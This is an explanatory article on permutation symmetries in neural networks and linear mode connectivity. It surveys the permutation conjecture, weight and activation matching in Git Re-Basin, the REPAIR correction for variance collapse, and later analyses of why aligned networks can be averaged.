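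where W_next holds the weights of the following layer. Since σ acts on each entry separately, σ(PWz + Pb) = Pσ(Wz + b), so the layer produces the same numbers in a new order. The next layer then undoes the reordering, because PᵀP is the identity. Every unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights, and only its place in the list changes. In a convolutional network, whole channels move in the same way.

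A layer of n units has n! possible orders. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units therefore has (512!)³, or about 10^3500. *Git Re-Basin* gives a slightly lower figure, 10^3498, and reports 10^55109 for a ResNet-50. Each ordering is a separate point in weight space with the same loss. All orderings are equally likely under random initialisation, so two runs that learned identical units would almost never have them in the same order.

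### A barrier between two copies of one network

A network with one input and two hidden ReLU units (ReLU is the rectified linear function, max(0, z)) is enough to show the problem. Network A has incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and −1, so it computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

Network B has the same two units in the other order, and therefore computes the same function. Mixing them with weight a on A and 1 − a on B gives:

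| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| B | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Mixture | 2a − 1, 1 − 2a | 2a − 1, 1 − 2a |

The mixture computes (1 − 2a)²x. A quarter of the way along the line, the output is x/4. At the midpoint every weight is zero, so the output is zero too. If the task is to reproduce the inputs 1 and −1, the mean squared error rises from 0 at both ends to 1 in the middle. Swapping B's two units makes its weights identical to A's, so every mixture of the two is the same network and there is no barrier.

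A curved path would not avoid the barrier either, as in Freeman and Bruna's two-unit counterexample. The first unit's incoming weight has to pass through zero on its way from 1 to −1, and at that point the second unit alone cannot reproduce both inputs.

### Earlier work on the symmetry

Robert Hecht-Nielsen described these symmetries in 1990. In *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019), Brea and colleagues found smooth low-loss paths between reordered copies of a network, passing through a point where two units exchange their weights. Şimşek and colleagues (2021) studied networks just wide enough to reach zero loss, whose reordered copies are isolated points. According to Entezari and colleagues, Şimşek's team showed that adding one unit per layer joins all these points into a single connected set.

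Linear networks show exactly how reordering can help. Inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two linear layers leaves the function unchanged. Invertible matrices with positive determinants are disconnected from those with negative determinants, which can split the zero-loss solutions into disconnected pieces. Swapping two units reverses the sign of the determinant. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this to prove that, for a class of linear networks with invertible weights, any two zero-loss solutions can be joined by a zero-loss path, though not necessarily a straight one, after a suitable reordering.

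Two groups had already used reordering in practice. Tatro and colleagues, in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020), aligned the units of two networks before training a curve between them. Alignment usually raised accuracy along the curve, and the curve needed less training. Networks with few weights for their task benefited most. Singh and Jaggi, in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* (2019), matched units to combine two networks into one. They treated the matching as a transport problem, in which one unit can be partly matched to several units of the other network. Neither group proposed that reordering might entirely remove the barrier on the straight line between typical trained networks.

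### What the conjecture states

In words, the conjecture is that most SGD solutions belong to a set whose members can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two of them. The formal version adds a condition on width. For a given architecture there is some width h such that, for all networks at least that wide, there exist a set S of solutions and a rule Q, which assigns a reordering to each member of S, with

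B(P(θ₁, Q(θ₁)), θ₂) ≈ 0 for all θ₁ and θ₂ in S.

Here P(θ, π) is the network θ with its hidden units reordered by π, and B is the barrier, measured from the straight line between the values at the two endpoints. SGD must also end in S with high probability.

The formula probably contains a slip. It reorders only θ₁, and the reordering does not depend on θ₂. But SGD is just as likely to produce any reordered copy of θ₂ as θ₂ itself, so such a reordering cannot make a barrier less likely. Taken literally, the formula would mean that sufficiently wide networks are connected without any reordering. The version in words avoids this by reordering both networks.

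It is still a strong claim, because each network gets one reordering that has to work with every other network in the set. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) calls this strong linear connectivity. A single shared basin would require this strong form, but the paper argues that the existing evidence supported only the weak form, in which each pair of networks may have its own reordering.

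The word "most" and the restriction to SGD are both essential to the conjecture. *REPAIR* (2022), a later paper with several of the same authors, nevertheless paraphrases it as covering all SGD solutions of a wide enough network. *Git Re-Basin* gives a counterexample using hand-built networks that perform well but have a barrier between them under every reordering. The conjecture is therefore about the solutions that training tends to find, and cannot follow from the architecture alone.

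Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also preserves a network's function. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, prove that reorderings, such rescalings and their combinations are the only invertible linear changes to a ReLU layer's inputs that a linear change to its outputs can undo. Entezari and colleagues left rescaling out because SGD tends towards solutions with balanced weights, so the scaling should already be approximately the same in two runs, whereas there is no similar reason to expect their units to be in the same order.

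### Barriers before any reordering

Entezari and colleagues first measured the barriers without reordering any hidden units. They trained networks from different initialisations, without augmentation or weight decay, until the loss fell to 0.01 or for at most 1,000 epochs (3,000 for fully connected networks). They evaluated only the midpoint of each line because they had found that it was almost always the worst point. The table gives the barrier in percentage points of training error. The fully connected network has one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and the small convolutional network has two convolutional layers of the same width. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

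| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1.7 | 31.7 | 48.6 | 79.7 |
| Small convolutional | 1.6 | 10.0 | 31.0 | 48.6 |
| VGG-16 | 89.6 | 87.9 | 89.8 | 98.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 88.5 | 84.4 | 89.7 | 99.0 |

On MNIST, the two shallow networks would count as connected without reordering under Frankle and colleagues' 2-point threshold. The midpoints between deep networks, however, do about as badly as random guessing. The barriers between deep networks can hardly get any higher, so they cannot be used to tell whether one pair is harder to connect than another.

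For the shallow networks, the barrier was larger where the test error was higher. The fully connected network had a test error of 1.6% on MNIST and 71.8% on CIFAR-100. The deep networks did not follow this pattern. VGG-16 had a barrier of nearly 90 points on MNIST, although its test error was only 0.7%.

As Entezari and colleagues widened the fully connected network from 8 units to 32,768, the barrier first rose and then fell, peaking near the width at which the network could just fit the training data. The fall began at smaller widths on easier datasets. The small convolutional network behaved similarly, but the barriers for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 stayed near their ceiling at every width tested. Replacing up to 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones raised the fully connected network's barrier slightly, but it still rose and then fell with width. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance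 in Linear Mode Connectivity* reports a similar pattern, a double descent in the barrier, that remains after reordering in networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate another network.

More depth made the barrier much larger. Adding hidden layers of 1,024 units to the fully connected network raised the barrier quickly, as did adding convolutional layers to the small convolutional network. VGGs with 11 to 19 layers and ResNets with 18 to 50 layers all had barriers near the maximum.

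### The search for a good reordering

Checking every order is feasible only for tiny networks. With one hidden layer of 16 units there are already about 2 × 10^13 orders, roughly the limit of what Entezari and colleagues considered practical. For anything larger they used simulated annealing, a general method for searching large sets of arrangements:

1. Start from some order of the units in each network.
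2. Swap a few randomly chosen units within their layers.
3. Average the weights of the reordered networks and measure the average's training error.
4. Keep the swap if the error falls. If it rises, keep the swap with a probability that depends on a "temperature", and otherwise undo it.
5. Lower the temperature and repeat, so that harmful swaps become rarer as the search goes on.

Accepting some harmful swaps early lets the search escape orders that no single swap improves. Entezari and colleagues also tried directly minimising the average barrier over all pairs of networks, which gave similar results but took much more computation.

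The search barely reduced the barriers when run on five networks at once. It reduced them considerably more with only two networks, one of them held fixed. The barriers of shallow networks then fell substantially on MNIST and SVHN, and some reached zero, including those of fully connected networks on MNIST with one, two or four hidden layers. Elsewhere, the search again failed as networks got deeper. It found no reordering that reduced the barrier for the VGGs and ResNets.

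Searching longer for a reordering lowered the barrier. For fully connected networks of width 16 on MNIST, it was 47 points after 10 steps, 19 after 1,000 and still 5.5 after 50,000. Each tenfold increase in steps cut the barrier by a growing factor, which approached two. Entezari and colleagues took this as a sign that the barrier might eventually reach zero. However, the extrapolation rests on five measurements of very small networks on the easiest dataset, and a run of 50,000 steps already took nearly three hours on a fast processor.

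### Real runs and reordered copies

Because the search was inconclusive, Entezari and colleagues used an indirect comparison. They took one trained network and made many copies, each with its hidden units in a random order. These copies satisfy the conjecture by construction, because undoing the shuffle removes the barrier between any two of them. They argued that if the barriers between independent runs behave like those between shuffled copies, then independent runs may also differ mainly in the order of their units.

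The two sets of barriers were very similar. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, they rose and fell together as width, depth and dataset changed. They also remained similar after simulated annealing, which succeeded and failed in the same settings on the shuffled copies as on the real runs.

This is weaker support than the number of networks suggests. For VGGs and ResNets, both sets of barriers are near the ceiling, so they would agree whatever the runs had learned. The agreement is more informative for shallow networks, but it has another possible explanation. Averaging two networks whose units are in unrelated orders blends each unit with an arbitrary partner. The resulting barrier may depend mostly on the general spread of the weights, which is the same in two runs with the same settings, and two networks could share that spread without having units that match one to one. The barrier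 that matters is the one under the best possible reordering, which is zero for the copies and unknown for the runs. Entezari and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare the two sets on this measure.

Bökman and Kahl took ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with random left-right flips and made a copy of a network with all its filters mirrored. The copy responds to an image as the original responds to the mirrored image. Networks trained with flips usually give the same answer to both images, so the copy computes nearly the same function as the original with its weights arranged differently. After the hidden units were reordered, the barrier between a network and its mirrored copy was lower than the barrier between two separately trained networks. Separately trained networks thus seem to differ by more than the order of their hidden units, at least at ordinary width and with a matching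 method that Bökman and Kahl describe as imperfect.

### A theorem about untrained networks

Entezari and colleagues proved one case of their conjecture, for networks with a single hidden layer and random weights. The network computes f(x) = vᵀσ(Ux), where σ is the ReLU function, x has d entries, and there are h hidden units with incoming weights U and outgoing weights v. Draw every entry of U uniformly from [−1/√d, 1/√d] and every entry of v from [−1/√h, 1/√h], and draw a second network in the same way. Then, for any input x of length √d, there is with high probability a reordering of the second network after which

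|f_mix(x) − a f₁(x) − (1 − a) f₂(x)| = Õ(h^(−1/(2d+4))),

where f_mix is the network with averaged weights and Õ leaves out logarithmic factors. In other words, averaging the weights comes close to averaging the outputs, which for a convex loss leaves almost no barrier.

The proof works by finding each unit a near-twin in the other network. Divide the cube of possible incoming weights into N small cells of side 2ξ. When h is large, each cell contains about h/N units from each network, give or take a number of order √h. Pair the units that share a cell, so that their incoming weights differ by at most 2ξ in each coordinate, and pair the leftovers, at most about N√h of them, at random. The outgoing weights do not have to match, because two units that respond alike can have their outgoing weights averaged without harm. The remaining errors have random signs and mostly cancel. Apart from logarithmic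 factors, the squared difference is then at most about

ξ²d + N/√h.

Smaller cells reduce the first term but increase the second, since N grows as ξ^(−d). Choosing ξ to balance the two gives the rate in the theorem.

That rate is even slower than the one Freeman and Bruna obtained for curved paths. For MNIST's 784 pixels, halving the bound takes about 2^1572 times as many hidden units. With ten inputs, it still takes about 17 million (2^24) times as many.

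The theorem does give a reason why width should help. A wide layer samples the possible units so densely that any unit in one network has a close counterpart in the other. The same reasoning would apply after training if the units in both runs were independent samples from one distribution, but the theorem does not cover how training changes them. Entezari and colleagues thought the theorem might extend to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which weights hardly move, and later authors have proved results for some trained networks.

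### Why a failed search cannot refute the conjecture

When a search finds no reordering that removes a barrier, either none exists or the search missed it. Simulated annealing could not reduce the barrier between shuffled copies of a VGG or a ResNet, even though a perfect reordering existed for every pair. Its failure on independently trained VGGs and ResNets therefore gives almost no evidence about whether a suitable reordering exists.

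Two other results suggest the same conclusion. For fully connected networks, Entezari and colleagues found better reorderings with a greedy method from a 2018 paper on compressing networks than with simulated annealing. The method pairs units by the similarity of their weights. The algorithms in *Git Re-Basin* could not connect networks early in training, but that paper also cites Benzing and colleagues (2022), who connected networks at initialisation by training them, finding a reordering of the trained networks, and applying it to the initial weights.

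*Git Re-Basin* concludes that the conjecture is "essentially impossible to disprove" for networks of realistic width, because their hidden units can be ordered in so many ways. The formal statement is even harder to refute, because it requires only that some sufficient width exists. Even if an exhaustive search found no good reordering for a network of 1,000 units, 10,000 might still be enough. Refuting the conjecture would require a proof that the barrier persists at every width for typical SGD solutions, and the known counterexample does not prove this because its networks did not come from SGD. Confirming the conjecture for a particular pair of networks is much easier, since it takes only one reordering that removes the barrier. Better matching algorithms found the first such reorderings for ResNets in 2022.

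## How were independently trained networks first joined by a straight line?

Simulated annealing had aligned only small, shallow networks. In September 2022, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa published three better matching methods in *Git Re-Basin* and used them to join two ResNets with different initialisations by a straight line without a barrier. Those ResNets were much wider than standard ResNets and used a different kind of normalisation layer. Alignment still left a large barrier between ordinary ResNets. Two months later, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues found in *REPAIR* that much of this barrier arises because activations shrink inside the averaged network, and that rescaling them removes most of the loss in accuracy.

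### Matching units by their activations

A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. If two networks have learned similar features, a unit in one should respond to the same images as some unit in the other. To pair the d units of a layer, activation matching runs n training images through networks A and B and records the activations in two tables, Z_A and Z_B, with d rows and n columns each. It then looks for the permutation matrix P that minimises

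‖Z_A − P Z_B‖².

Reordering the rows of Z_B does not change their size, so the same P also maximises the total similarity of the matched pairs, which one reads from the table S = Z_A Z_Bᵀ. The entry in row i and column j is large when unit i of A and unit j of B respond strongly to the same images. The task is to pick one entry from every row and every column so that their sum is as large as possible. Mathematicians call this a linear assignment problem. Take a layer of two units with these similarities:

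| | Unit 1 of B | Unit 2 of B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 of A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unit 2 of A | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Keeping B's order gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 and swapping its units gives 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, so swapping is the better assignment. A method that matched the most similar pair first would choose the 0.9 pair and leave the other two units matched with a similarity of only 0.1.

With two units, one can compare both orders. For wide layers, the Hungarian algorithm (1955) finds the best order in a number of steps that grows roughly as the cube of the number of units. Each layer can be matched separately, because the match in one layer does not affect the similarities in another. Li and colleagues had already matched units by the correlation of their activations in 2015, and *Git Re-Basin* reports that correlations work equally well.

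### Matching units by their weights

Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering of B that brings its weights as close as possible to A's, which again means maximising an overlap. For a network with two hidden layers, and so three weight matrices, the overlap is

⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₃ᴬ, W₃ᴮP₂ᵀ⟩,

where ⟨X, Y⟩ multiplies the corresponding entries of two matrices and adds up the results. The middle term contains both permutations, so the best order for either hidden layer depends on the order of the other. A network with one hidden layer has no such term, and the Hungarian algorithm solves its matching exactly.

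With two or more hidden layers, exact weight matching is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Ainsworth and colleagues prove this from the quadratic assignment problem, in which one has to place d factories on d sites so that the total cost of shipping goods between them is as low as possible. A matrix C holds the shipments and a matrix D the distances, and a single permutation has to reorder both the rows and the columns of C. The middle term of weight matching allows separate permutations, P and Q, for rows and columns. The proof forces them to be equal by adding a large number λ to the diagonal of C and subtracting it from the diagonal of D. Multiplying out then produces the term

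−λ² tr(PQᵀ),

where the trace, tr, counts the places in which P and Q agree. For large enough λ this term outweighs all the others, so the minimum has P = Q, and what remains is the factory problem. The proof also rules out any fast method that always comes within a fixed factor of the best overlap, unless the factory problem has one too.

A hardness proof concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier. The algorithm in *Git Re-Basin* accepts an approximate answer:

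1. Leave B's units in their original order.
2. Go through the hidden layers in random order. At each one, hold the neighbouring layers fixed and build a similarity table that adds the overlap of the units' incoming weights to the overlap of their outgoing weights.
3. Solve the assignment problem for that table and reorder the layer.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no layer changes.

Every change raises the total overlap and the number of orders is finite, so the procedure must stop. However, it may stop at an arrangement that could be improved only by changing several layers at once. The procedure took 3 seconds for a fully connected network, 33 seconds for a ResNet-50 and 194 seconds for a very wide ResNet-20.

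Repeated passes and outgoing weights both improve the matching. Singh and Jaggi's weight-based method goes through the layers once, from input to output, and compares only incoming weights. Suppose two units in a layer have nearly identical incoming weights, but later layers use only unit 1 in A and only unit 2 in B. Incoming weights alone are not enough to match these two units. In a small example of this kind, each network reproduces its input almost exactly. After one-way matching, the averaged network returns only half the input, while matching in both directions preserves the function. On ImageNet, the average of two ResNet-50s reached 1.4% accuracy with Singh and Jaggi's method and 51.0% with Ainsworth and colleagues' weight matching. When Ainsworth and colleagues limited their algorithm to a single pass, accuracy fell to about 7%.

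The algorithm still commits to definite matches from its first step. In *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026) argue that this can spread early mistakes from layer to layer, and that random layer order makes the result depend on chance. Their method works from input to output and starts with soft matches, in which a unit can partly correspond to several others. It sharpens these into a permutation over three rounds, then finishes with ordinary weight matching. It lowered the barrier between independently trained neural radiance fields, networks that each store a three-dimensional scene in their weights. Horioka and colleagues also point out that most existing methods can undo a random shuffle of a single network. The weight-matching algorithm in *Git Re-Basin* does so in three or four passes, but this is little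 evidence that it can align networks that have learned different units.

### Searching for a reordering with gradients

Neither of these methods considers the loss between the two networks. The remaining method in *Git Re-Basin*, the straight-through estimator, tries to minimise the loss of the midpoint itself. Gradient descent needs small steps, and a permutation cannot change by small steps, so the method works with an auxiliary set of weights that can move freely:

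1. Set the auxiliary weights equal to A's weights.
2. Use weight matching to find the reordering of B that lies closest to the auxiliary weights.
3. Average this reordered B with A, and compute the gradient of the average's loss on a batch of training data.
4. Apply the gradient to the auxiliary weights as if step 2 had not replaced them, and return to step 2.

The search begins from the weight-matching solution, because the auxiliary weights start at A. The search gave the lowest barriers of the three methods but required a very large amount of computation. Weight matching gave barriers nearly as low without using any data.

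### Where the barrier disappeared

On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 512 units. Test loss was lower in the middle of the line than at its ends, although this does not mean that the averaged network classified more digits correctly. When Ainsworth and colleagues merged five such networks into one, the test loss fell from an average of 0.129 to 0.073 because the merged network's confidence matched its accuracy better. Its accuracy was 98.3%, compared with at least 98.5% for each of the five.

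On CIFAR-10, alignment did not remove the barrier between two ResNet-20s at the standard width, but the barrier shrank as the networks got wider and reached zero at 32 times that width. A convolutional layer's weights connect every input channel to every output channel, so multiplying the width by 32 multiplies the number of weights by about a thousand. The networks that *Git Re-Basin* joined therefore had roughly 280 million weights each, and they were trained on 50,000 small images.

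Ainsworth and colleagues also replaced batch normalisation, which standard ResNets use, with layer normalisation in both ResNet-20 and VGG-16. This change turned out to be important, but they mention it only in their appendix. Jordan and colleagues repeated the experiment with layer normalisation and got similar barriers up to eight times the standard width, but at 32 times their barrier was higher than the one *Git Re-Basin* reports.

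For ImageNet, Ainsworth and colleagues used two standard-width ResNet-50s with batch normalisation. Weight matching cut the barrier by 67%, but accuracy at the midpoint was only 51%, compared with roughly 76% for a typical ResNet-50. They suspected that wider networks would close the gap.

Their list of known failures shows that factors other than width and the difficulty of the data also matter. The methods failed on VGGs trained on MNIST, the easiest of the datasets. They also failed on fully connected MNIST networks when the learning rate was too low for SGD or too high for Adam. They failed on ConvNeXt too, an image classifier that has few permutation symmetries because many of its convolutions process each channel separately.

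### Connectivity early in training and at initialisation

The matching methods in *Git Re-Basin* fail early in training. The barrier that remained between fully connected networks after alignment disappeared only gradually as they trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

At almost the same time, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) reported a seemingly contrary result in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*. They trained two fully connected networks for five epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, found a reordering by activation matching, and applied it to the networks' initial random weights. The average of the two untrained networks classified images well above chance, although each alone performed at chance. Averaging more than two networks improved the result further.

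The experiments are compatible because *Git Re-Basin* tried to find the reordering from the networks as they were at each point in training, while Benzing and colleagues used information from later in training. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* reports that weight matching relies on large weights that appear late in training, and that it performs as well as activation matching only on trained networks. The failure of weight matching early in training may therefore be due to the method rather than the loss landscape.

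Benzing and colleagues' conclusion that untrained networks already lie in one valley of the loss is less certain. Two networks that both guess have no accuracy to lose along the line between them, so the only surprising result is that their average does better than chance. But the units in a wide layer can be ordered in so many ways that using the training data to choose an order is itself a way of fitting the data. Another of their methods makes this explicit by skipping the training and picking the order for which a step from one random network towards the other lowers the loss. Its averages perform about as well as those from the first method. These results establish the weaker claim that wide random layers contain enough useful units to build a modest classifier.

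For convolutional networks at initialisation, neither method found a reordering that gave the averaged network an accuracy notably above chance. After training, alignment reduced the barrier between convolutional networks, but a substantial barrier remained in most settings, even with wide layers. The barrier grew when the learning rate was close to the point where training becomes unstable. Benzing and colleagues took this as evidence against Entezari and colleagues' conjecture for convolutional networks. But they did not correct for the loss of variance that *REPAIR* describes, which may account for part of the barrier.

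### Why an averaged network loses its signal

The success of *Git Re-Basin* on ResNets was puzzling at first. Singh and Jaggi had aligned two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a method that includes ordinary activation matching as a special case. The midpoint between the networks reached only 77% accuracy, compared with more than 93% at the endpoints. This left a barrier of 16 points, whereas *Git Re-Basin* found almost none.

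Jordan and colleagues explained the difference by looking at how much each unit's value varies from image to image. Let X₁ and X₂ be the values of two matched units in the first layer, before the non-linear function, with equal variance σ² and correlation r. Averaging the weights averages these values, and the variance of the average is

Var(½X₁ + ½X₂) = ¼(σ² + σ² + 2rσ²) = ½(1 + r)σ².

Two units that respond identically (r = 1) lose no variance, while unrelated units lose half of it. Jordan and colleagues found that matched units typically have a correlation of about 0.4, which leaves 70% of the variance.

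If each layer kept 70% of the variance it received, 17% would remain after five layers and less than 3% after ten. The formula is exact only for the first layer, because later layers of the averaged network receive inputs that neither original network produces, but the measured variance also shrank with depth. It had almost vanished by the last layer of a 35-layer fully connected network, and it fell by more than a factor of ten in VGGs and ResNet-50s. Jordan and colleagues call this variance collapse. A unit that has nearly the same value for every image carries almost no information, so the averaged network can hardly distinguish one image from another.

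Batch normalisation does not prevent the collapse, because after training it uses stored values for the mean and spread. In the averaged network, these values come from the two original networks and are too large for the shrunken activations. Layer normalisation instead computes a mean and spread across the units of a layer for each new input, which probably restores the signal at every layer before the losses compound. In ResNet-20s eight times the standard width, the midpoint of two aligned networks reached 90.3% accuracy with layer normalisation and 32.3% with batch normalisation. This difference explains the conflict between Singh and Jaggi's result and the one in *Git Re-Basin*. However, layer normalisation gives a slightly worse classifier, as ResNet-20 reached 92.4% with it and 93.6% with batch normalisation.

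### Rescaling the activations

The correction in *REPAIR* gives every selected channel of the mixed network a mean and a spread between those of the same channel in the two original networks. If the mixture has weight a on network 1 and 1 − a on network 2, it requires

mean(X_mix) = a mean(X₁) + (1 − a) mean(X₂),

std(X_mix) = a std(X₁) + (1 − a) std(X₂),

where std is the standard deviation. At the midpoint of the first layer, with equal spreads and r = 0.4, this means multiplying the variation by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2.

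A quick version calculates such factors for all layers from measurements on the two original networks. It is only approximate beyond the first layer, but it worked for fully connected networks on MNIST. Without it, averages of more than six layers fell below 90% accuracy, and with it they stayed above 90% up to 27 layers. Harder cases such as ResNet-50 on ImageNet need an exact version:

1. Run about 5,000 training images through the two original networks, and record the mean and spread of every selected channel.
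2. Insert a batch normalisation layer after each corresponding layer of the mixed network, and set its output to the desired mean and spread.
3. Run training images through the mixed network, so that the inserted layers can measure the actual mean and spread of their inputs.
4. Fix these measurements and merge the inserted layers into the neighbouring weights.

The procedure uses no labels or training steps. The table gives the midpoint's test accuracy in per cent. All the networks have batch normalisation unless otherwise noted.

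| Networks and data | Aligned | Aligned and rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0 | 94.1 |
| ResNet-20, 8 times standard width, CIFAR-10 | 32.3 | 94.4 |
| The same with layer normalisation | 90.3 | 93.2 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | below 1 | 41.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | below 1 | 56.5 |
| ResNet-50, double width, ImageNet | below 1 | 64.2 |

The original ResNet-18s had 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the barrier fell from 29.5 points to 1.4. The paper's headline 90% reduction appears to be measured from Singh and Jaggi's 16 points. Between ResNet-50s on ImageNet, the barrier fell by 74%, from 76 points to 20, and doubling the width reduced it to 12.9. This supports the suspicion that ImageNet needs wider networks, but it does not show that making them wide enough would remove the barrier.

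Variance collapse also explains much of the effect of depth that Entezari and colleagues had observed. The barrier between aligned VGGs on CIFAR-10 grew as the number of layers rose from 11 to 19, but after rescaling it was small and roughly the same at every depth.

Both steps seem necessary at ordinary widths. When Jordan and colleagues rescaled mixtures of unaligned networks, performance improved near the ends of the line, but the midpoint performed well only when the networks were also aligned. In wide networks, rescaling alone can help considerably. *Harmony in Diversity* (2024) reports that the average of two unaligned VGG-11s of eight times the standard width did no better than chance on CIFAR-10, but exceeded 70% accuracy after rescaling. The same paper reports that averages of VGGs aligned with general linear maps instead of permutations did well without rescaling. Such maps can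 combine several units to approximate one, which may make the matched units more correlated and so preserve more of the variance.

Because the rescaling depends on the mixing value, the corrected networks lie on a path that bends away from the straight line between the aligned weights. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that networks of practical width without layer normalisation appear to need some such correction. *Model Merging* (2026) still describes mismatched activation statistics as a reason why barriers persist after good alignment. Strictly speaking, the straight-line results of 2022 therefore cover fully connected networks and very wide ResNets with layer normalisation.

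Both groups also merged networks trained on different data. They divided CIFAR-100 so that one network saw 80% of the images from the first fifty classes and 20% of those from the other fifty, and the other network saw the reverse. In *Git Re-Basin*, the best mixture of two aligned networks had a test loss of 1.73, lower than either network alone, and with rescaling Jordan and colleagues reached 1.30. However, their control experiment weakens the case for merging. Each network overpredicted the classes it saw most often, and scaling down its outputs for those classes gave a better result than the best mixture.

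### Averaging weights as averaging activations

These experiments show that alignment works in some networks, but not why averaging the weights of two aligned networks preserves what they compute. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, examined the layers inside the mixed network. Write f_ℓ(W) for the activations in layer ℓ of the network with weights W. They found that, for some positive number c,

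c f_ℓ(aW₁ + (1 − a)W₂) ≈ a f_ℓ(W₁) + (1 − a) f_ℓ(W₂)

in nearly every layer, for every mixing value they tested. Mixing the weights thus has almost the same effect as mixing the activations. They call this layerwise linear feature connectivity.

The property appeared whenever two networks were linearly mode connected, both for aligned independent networks and for copies that had split after a few epochs. Independent networks without alignment did not have it. The ResNets in the alignment experiments again had 32 times the standard width. The two networks' activations clearly differed, so the property was not a trivial result of their being the same. At the output layer, the property limits the error just as linearity in the weights would, so no mixture can have more than twice the error of the worse network.

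To see what the property requires, let h_A and h_B be the activations of one layer in the two networks, and W_A and W_B the weights of the next. If the midpoint's activations are the average of h_A and h_B, its next layer computes

½(W_A + W_B) · ½(h_A + h_B) = ¼(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + W_A h_B + W_B h_A).

The average of what the two networks compute is ½(W_A h_A + W_B h_B). The two expressions are equal if swapping the inputs leaves the sum unchanged, that is, if W_A h_B + W_B h_A = W_A h_A + W_B h_B, a condition Zhou and colleagues call commutativity. The rectified linear function must also preserve the average, which it does when matched units have the same sign on each input. They prove that the two conditions together give the layerwise property with c = 1, and they found both approximately satisfied in connected networks.

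This also helps to explain variance collapse. If the property holds exactly, the midpoint's activations in every layer are the average of the two networks' activations. Each layer then loses variance only because those activations are imperfectly correlated, and the loss does not compound across layers. If commutativity fails, half the terms above apply one network's weights to the other's activations. These terms can contribute little useful signal, so the next layer receives a weaker input. The steady loss of variance in ordinary ResNets is a sign that their layers lack the property.

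Rearranging the commutativity condition gives

(W_A − W_B)(h_A − h_B) = 0.

Weight matching is an attempt to shrink the left factor, and activation matching is an attempt to shrink the right one. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why both methods succeed. Minimising the product directly would be another quadratic assignment problem.

### What weight matching brings into line

Weight matching barely shrinks the left factor, which is a problem for this explanation. In *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) measured the distance between the weights of two networks before and after matching. They also predicted the barrier from the slope and curvature of the loss at the two networks, using a formula much like that of Singh and colleagues. The prediction should be accurate if matching brings the networks close together.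 The table gives loss barriers at the midpoint, where a negative value means the loss was lower than the average of the two networks' losses.

| Networks and data | Reduction in distance | Predicted barrier | Measured barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 4 times standard width, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 2.96 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-20, 16 times standard width, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 7.52 | 0.17 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 17.9% | 0.93 | −0.18 |
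| Fully connected, MNIST | 20.3% | 0.04 | −0.03 |

If two networks' weight vectors have equal norm and a cosine similarity of 0 before alignment, reducing the distance between them by 7% raises that similarity to only about 0.14. The aligned networks are still far apart, and the loss along the line between them is much lower than one would expect from the curvature at its ends.

Ito and colleagues instead explain the low barrier by the directions in which each layer acts most strongly. The singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum,

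W = Σ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ,

in which an input along the direction vᵢ produces an output along uᵢ, stretched by the singular value sᵢ. In ten networks trained from different seeds, the singular values of the hidden layers were almost identical, so the networks differed mainly in their directions. Reordering the units changes the directions and leaves the values alone. Writing P for the permutation of a layer's outputs and P′ for that of its inputs, the layer's share of the overlap in weight matching becomes

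Σ sᵢᴬsⱼᴮ (uᵢᴬ · Puⱼᴮ)(vᵢᴬ · P′vⱼᴮ),

summed over all i and j. Pairs of directions with large singular values count most, so weight matching aligns those first. Most of the distance can remain, because it lies in the many weaker directions.

This is enough if the inputs to a layer point mainly along its strongest directions, and Ito and colleagues found that they do in hidden layers. In a small example, they built two 3-by-3 matrices that share their strongest direction and differ in the others. The distance between the matrices is about three quarters of the size of either one, yet both give the same output for an input along the shared direction. Commutativity requires the product of the difference in weights and the difference in activations to be near zero, and this can happen even when neither difference is small.

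The alignment in real networks was only partial. The strongest directions of VGG-11 and ResNet-20 scored at most about 0.2, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unmatched networks score about 0. Activation matching gave similar scores, which suggests that it works for the same reason.

If the account is right, networks with fewer strong directions should also be easier to align. Ito and colleagues found that higher learning rates and stronger weight decay reduce the proportion of large singular values, and they cite a 2024 study by Qu and Horvath in which the same changes made networks easier to connect. Benzing and colleagues had found that higher learning rates made the barrier larger for convolutional networks, but their rates were almost high enough to make training unstable, so the effect may reverse in that range.

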